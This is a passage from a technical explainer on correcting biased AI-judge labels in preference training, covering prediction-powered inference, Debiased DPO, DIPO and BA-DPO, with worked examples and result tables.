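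A reward model doesn't receive the metadata, so it can link this lead only to features of the text. If revised answers tend to be more detailed or more careful about uncertainty, it could learn to penalize those qualities, and the policy would then move towards the style of first drafts. If first drafts and revisions read alike, the lead would mostly act as noise in the reward model's training.

Anchoring poses a more direct risk when developers use scores to filter training data. If they train only on answers that reach the pass mark, a judge that behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 20-text experiment would reject many revisions it would otherwise have accepted. The policy would then be trained on fewer successful revisions, even if no reward model were trained on the scores.

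## Correcting AI labels with a small set of human labels, 2026

Rewriting pairs or subtracting a length effect corrects only biases that someone has already identified. A statistical correction works even when developers don't know why the judge differs from people. People and the judge both label a small random sample of pairs, and developers measure how far their labels differ. They then subtract that difference from the result for a much larger set that only the judge has labelled.

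### Subtracting the difference

Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs from the same source, the judge picks the longer answer in 70% and people pick it in 55%. The judge's rate on those 500 pairs is 15 points too high, so the corrected rate for the 10,000 pairs is 70 − 15 = 55%.

In this case the result is the same as the human figure. The 10,000 AI labels help when the small sample is unusual. If the 500 pairs happened to contain more good long answers, the judge might choose the longer answer in 73% of them and people in 58%. The estimate from the human labels alone would then be 58%, while the corrected estimate would still be 70 − 15 = 55%.

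Machine-learning researchers have called this prediction-powered inference since 2023. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. With n doubly labelled pairs and N others, its variance is

Var(human label − judge's label)/n + Var(judge's label)/N.

The first term dominates because n is small. If people and the judge disagree on 25% of pairs in the example, the 95% margin of error is 4.3 points. Increasing the number of AI labels from 10,000 to a million would reduce it only to 4.2, but increasing the number of pairs labelled by both people and the judge from 500 to 2,000 would reduce it to 2.3.

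A judge that often disagrees with people can make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. A tuned version prevents this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor λ, which is close to 1 for a judge that predicts people's choices well and close to 0 for one that doesn't. The table gives margins of error for the example, in percentage points.

| Pairs on which people and the judge disagree | 500 human labels alone | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
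|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 25% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 35% | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

At 25% disagreement, the tuned correction makes 500 human labels as useful as about 660 without it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, larger savings appeared only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

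### When one correction doesn't fit

Correcting for the judge's average error can give the right result overall but the wrong one for every group. Suppose the judge overstates the preference for longer answers by 25 points on everyday questions and 5 points on coding, and each makes up half the data. Subtracting the average of 15 points leaves an error of 10 points in both groups. As Mozer points out for a similar case, more human labels don't reduce such an error. Estimating the judge's error separately for each group reduces it, but requires enough human labels in each group.

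The correction can also fail on new data. If people and the judge disagree on 25% of pairs in the example, the judge picks the longer answer in 90.9% of the pairs where people prefer it and 44.4% of those where they don't. Now take a new set in which people would prefer the longer answer 75% of the time. The judge would pick it in 79.3% of pairs, and subtracting 15 points would give 64.3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula based on the two rates, which gives the right figure:

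(0.793 − 0.444) / (0.909 − 0.444) = 0.75.

It works as long as the two rates stay the same on the new data.

Choosing the most informative pairs for labelling creates a similar problem, because errors that cancel in a random sample may not cancel in a selected one. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, therefore choose pairs that help separate human preferences from the judge's bias. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, their method reduced the estimated shortfall of the resulting policy by 29.1% compared with a selection method that did not separate the two.

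### Debiased DPO

Training a policy requires a corrected loss instead of a corrected percentage. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, revised in December 2026, apply the same subtraction to DPO. Their method, Debiased DPO, has four steps:

1. Average the DPO loss over the large set, using the judge's labels.
2. Have the judge label the human-labelled pairs too.
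3. For each of these pairs, calculate the loss with the judge's label minus the loss with the human label.
4. Average these differences, with a weight w for each pair, and subtract the result from the first average.

If ℓ is the DPO loss on one pair, the full loss is

(1/N) Σ ℓ(judge's label) − (1/n) Σ w[ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)].

In the length example, let u be the reward lead that the policy gives the longer answer, and set all weights to 1. The loss is −log σ(u) if the label favours the longer answer and −log σ(−u) if it favours the shorter one, and the second loss minus the first is u. Pairs on which people and the judge agree therefore add nothing to the correction. Each pair on which only the judge prefers the longer answer adds u, and each pair on which only people prefer it subtracts u. If the first kind of disagreement occurs on 20% of pairs and the second on 5%, the correction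 adds 0.15u to the average loss.

With the judge's labels alone, the loss is lowest when σ(u) = 0.70, a lead of 0.85 points. With the correction, it is lowest when σ(u) = 0.55, a lead of 0.20. At β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 7 with the correction and about 4,800 without it. Simply adding the 500 human labels to the 10,000 AI labels would change little, because the longer answer would still win in 69% of the combined set.

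The correction has a weakness that ordinary DPO lacks. Because it is proportional to u, a policy flexible enough to memorize the disputed pairs could lower the loss without limit by favouring the human choice ever more strongly. Xia and colleagues' theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards, and they trained their models for only one pass over the data.

The weights are needed because the two sets usually contain different kinds of answers. The large set might come from the model in training and the human-labelled set from an older public dataset. If each answer in a human-labelled pair is twice as likely to be produced by the large set's source as by the human-labelled set's source, the pair gets a weight of 4. Xia and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart, then limited them to between 0.8 and 1.25. In a test on summaries, these weights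 raised the win rate from 74.0% to 74.6%, which is within the margin of error.

In their theory, the part of the error that comes from the human-labelled set depends on the disagreement rate divided by n, the number of human labels. A judge that disagrees with people half as often therefore needs half as many human labels for the same accuracy.

### DIPO and the experiments

The companion method, DIPO, builds on identity preference optimization (IPO) and doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. IPO uses a KL penalty and trains a policy to raise the probability that people prefer its answers to the starting model's. The judge estimates this probability on newly written answers, and DIPO subtracts from that estimate the weighted difference between the judge's and people's labels on the human-labelled set. A variant, DIPO+, adds a second estimate based only on human labels.

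Xia and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, using models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They built simple biases into the judges. The summary judge, for example, always chose the longer summary if the two differed in length by more than 4.5 words. The judges agreed with the target labels on 63% to 67% of pairs.

Models, not people, supplied the "human" labels in these experiments. A sentiment model labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the data for the other two tasks. The table gives win rates in percent when 20% of the pairs had these target labels. The sentiment model scored the reviews, while Haiku and GPT-6 Luna compared the other outputs with answers from the datasets. Luna played no part in training.

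| Method | Reviews | Summaries, Haiku | Summaries, GPT | Dialogue, Haiku | Dialogue, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 83.1 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 53.8 |
| Debiased DPO | 86.8 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| DPO, all target labels | 89.9 | 81.6 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| IPO, mixed labels | 70.2 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| DIPO | 73.5 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| DIPO+ | 86.8 | 75.8 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 57.6 |
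| IPO, all target labels | 89.5 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 63.6 | 59.1 |

Debiased DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed labels and full target labels. With target labels on 10% of the summary pairs, about 1,500, it won 73.4% of the comparisons judged by Haiku, slightly more than the 72.5% that ordinary DPO won with target labels on 30%. The two methods did about equally well when GPT-6 Luna was the judge.

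DIPO+ made the largest gains, but part of them may not come from correcting bias. Its extra term doubles the weight on winning but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as halving the penalty. A fair comparison would give IPO the weaker penalty too. The table also lacks a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with target labels, so it doesn't show how much the AI labels contributed after correction. Each result comes from a single training run.

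### When people share the bias

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth, an assumption that Lee and colleagues state explicitly. But people also favour features such as lists and agreement with the user, at least in some datasets. If the longer answer is actually better in only 50% of pairs in the example, the corrected 55% is still 5 points too high. If people and the judge share a bias equally, there is no difference to subtract and the bias remains. The correction could even make a good judge worse. Recent judges tend to penalize padding, so if annotators rewarded it, matching their labels would bring the bias back.

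The objection is weaker for questions of taste, where people's choices are arguably the target, than for questions of fact. The correction is also still useful for removing biases that only the judge has. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) takes a sensible middle position by treating agreement with human labels as a noisy target.

Another approach is to model the annotators' errors. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the assumed rationality of the annotator from question to question. On one dataset with three biased responses for every unbiased one, this raised accuracy to 67.6%, while methods that assumed a fixed level of rationality stayed near 2%.

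Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate each annotator's bias directly, although developers must first name the feature concerned. Bias-adjusted DPO gives annotator k a number θₖ for how much they favour answers with that feature. If u is now the chosen answer's lead, the loss is

−log σ(u + θₖ(δ_chosen − δ_rejected)),

where δ is 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it. Suppose an annotator favours long answers by 0.8. At the start of training, a pair in which they chose the long answer gets a weight of 0.31 instead of the usual 0.5, and one in which they chose the short answer gets 0.69.

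Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on a known bias by adding signatures to answers from UltraFeedback, using first names associated with a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators favoured woman-coded names and, on average, black-coded ones. Before DPO, a small Qwen model used each group of names about equally often. After DPO, it gave woman-coded names a probability of 0.96 and black-coded names 0.99. BA-DPO, with a single bias parameter per feature for all annotators, lowered these to 0.55 and 0.61. Across the two main models tested, it removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

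They also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments from 227 real annotators. The table shows the length results for the same small model. The gap is the accuracy of the policy's implied rewards in predicting annotators' choices when one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, minus their accuracy when the lengths are closer.

| Method | Average length in tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|
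| Before preference training | 289 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 |
| BA-DPO, one parameter for all | 341 | 0.019 |
| BA-DPO, one per annotator | 335 | 0.001 |
| R-DPO, a fixed cost per token | 311 | −0.040 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length. R-DPO removed more, but it seems to have overcorrected, since its gap was negative. Estimating a separate parameter for each annotator hardly changed the policy compared with using one shared parameter, but the separate estimates did identify which simulated annotators were most biased.

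The objection also applies to BA-DPO, because votes can't separate a bias that everyone shares from a real difference in quality. Suppose two annotators favour long answers by 0.9 and 0.3. Length may deserve no reward, in which case these numbers are their biases, or it may deserve 0.3, in which case their biases are 0.6 and 0. Both explanations predict the same votes. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model, but developers can choose another target. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target a normative decision. They suggest estimating the shared bias from a few judgments by annotators known to be unbiased, which again requires trusted labels.

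### Human checking at scale

Careful procedures can make human labels more trustworthy. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined such labels with AI labelling to curate 40 million preference pairs, and kept 26 million of them. They used the human labels to find a reward model's mistakes and to guide the language models that labelled more data, rather than to estimate an error and subtract it.

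In the first stage, annotators checked pairs. They had to verify factual claims with a search engine and check code by having it run. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs, which several language models labelled using comparable human-labelled pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

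The second stage needed no further human work. If the reward model's preference matched a pair's existing label, the pair could stay without relabelling. Otherwise, language models chose its label. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, also filtered the pairs.

The researchers measured how much each part in the first round raised the average score on reward model benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. In a separate test of human labelling, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, while those who followed the full protocol raised it to 74.2. The 0.4-point gain is within the 0.6-point variation between the data subsets, so ordinary human labelling may have added nothing. Knowing that a person made a label therefore reveals little about its quality, which matters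 for any correction that treats human labels as the truth.

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve the reward model. But a model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, beat the previous best open model, which was nearly nine times as large. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6.

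Style bias also fell, although the corrections did not target any particular feature. On RM-Bench, the final model trained without the reversed pairs was right on 97.0% of the Easy pairs and 86.5% of the Hard ones, where style favours the wrong answer. The previous best open model scored 92.1% and 54.0%. The starting model also mattered, since a Qwen model of similar size trained on the same 26 million pairs reached only 70.1% on the Hard pairs. The automatic stage can still preserve a bias that the reward model shares with the original labels, because a pair passes without another check when the two agree.
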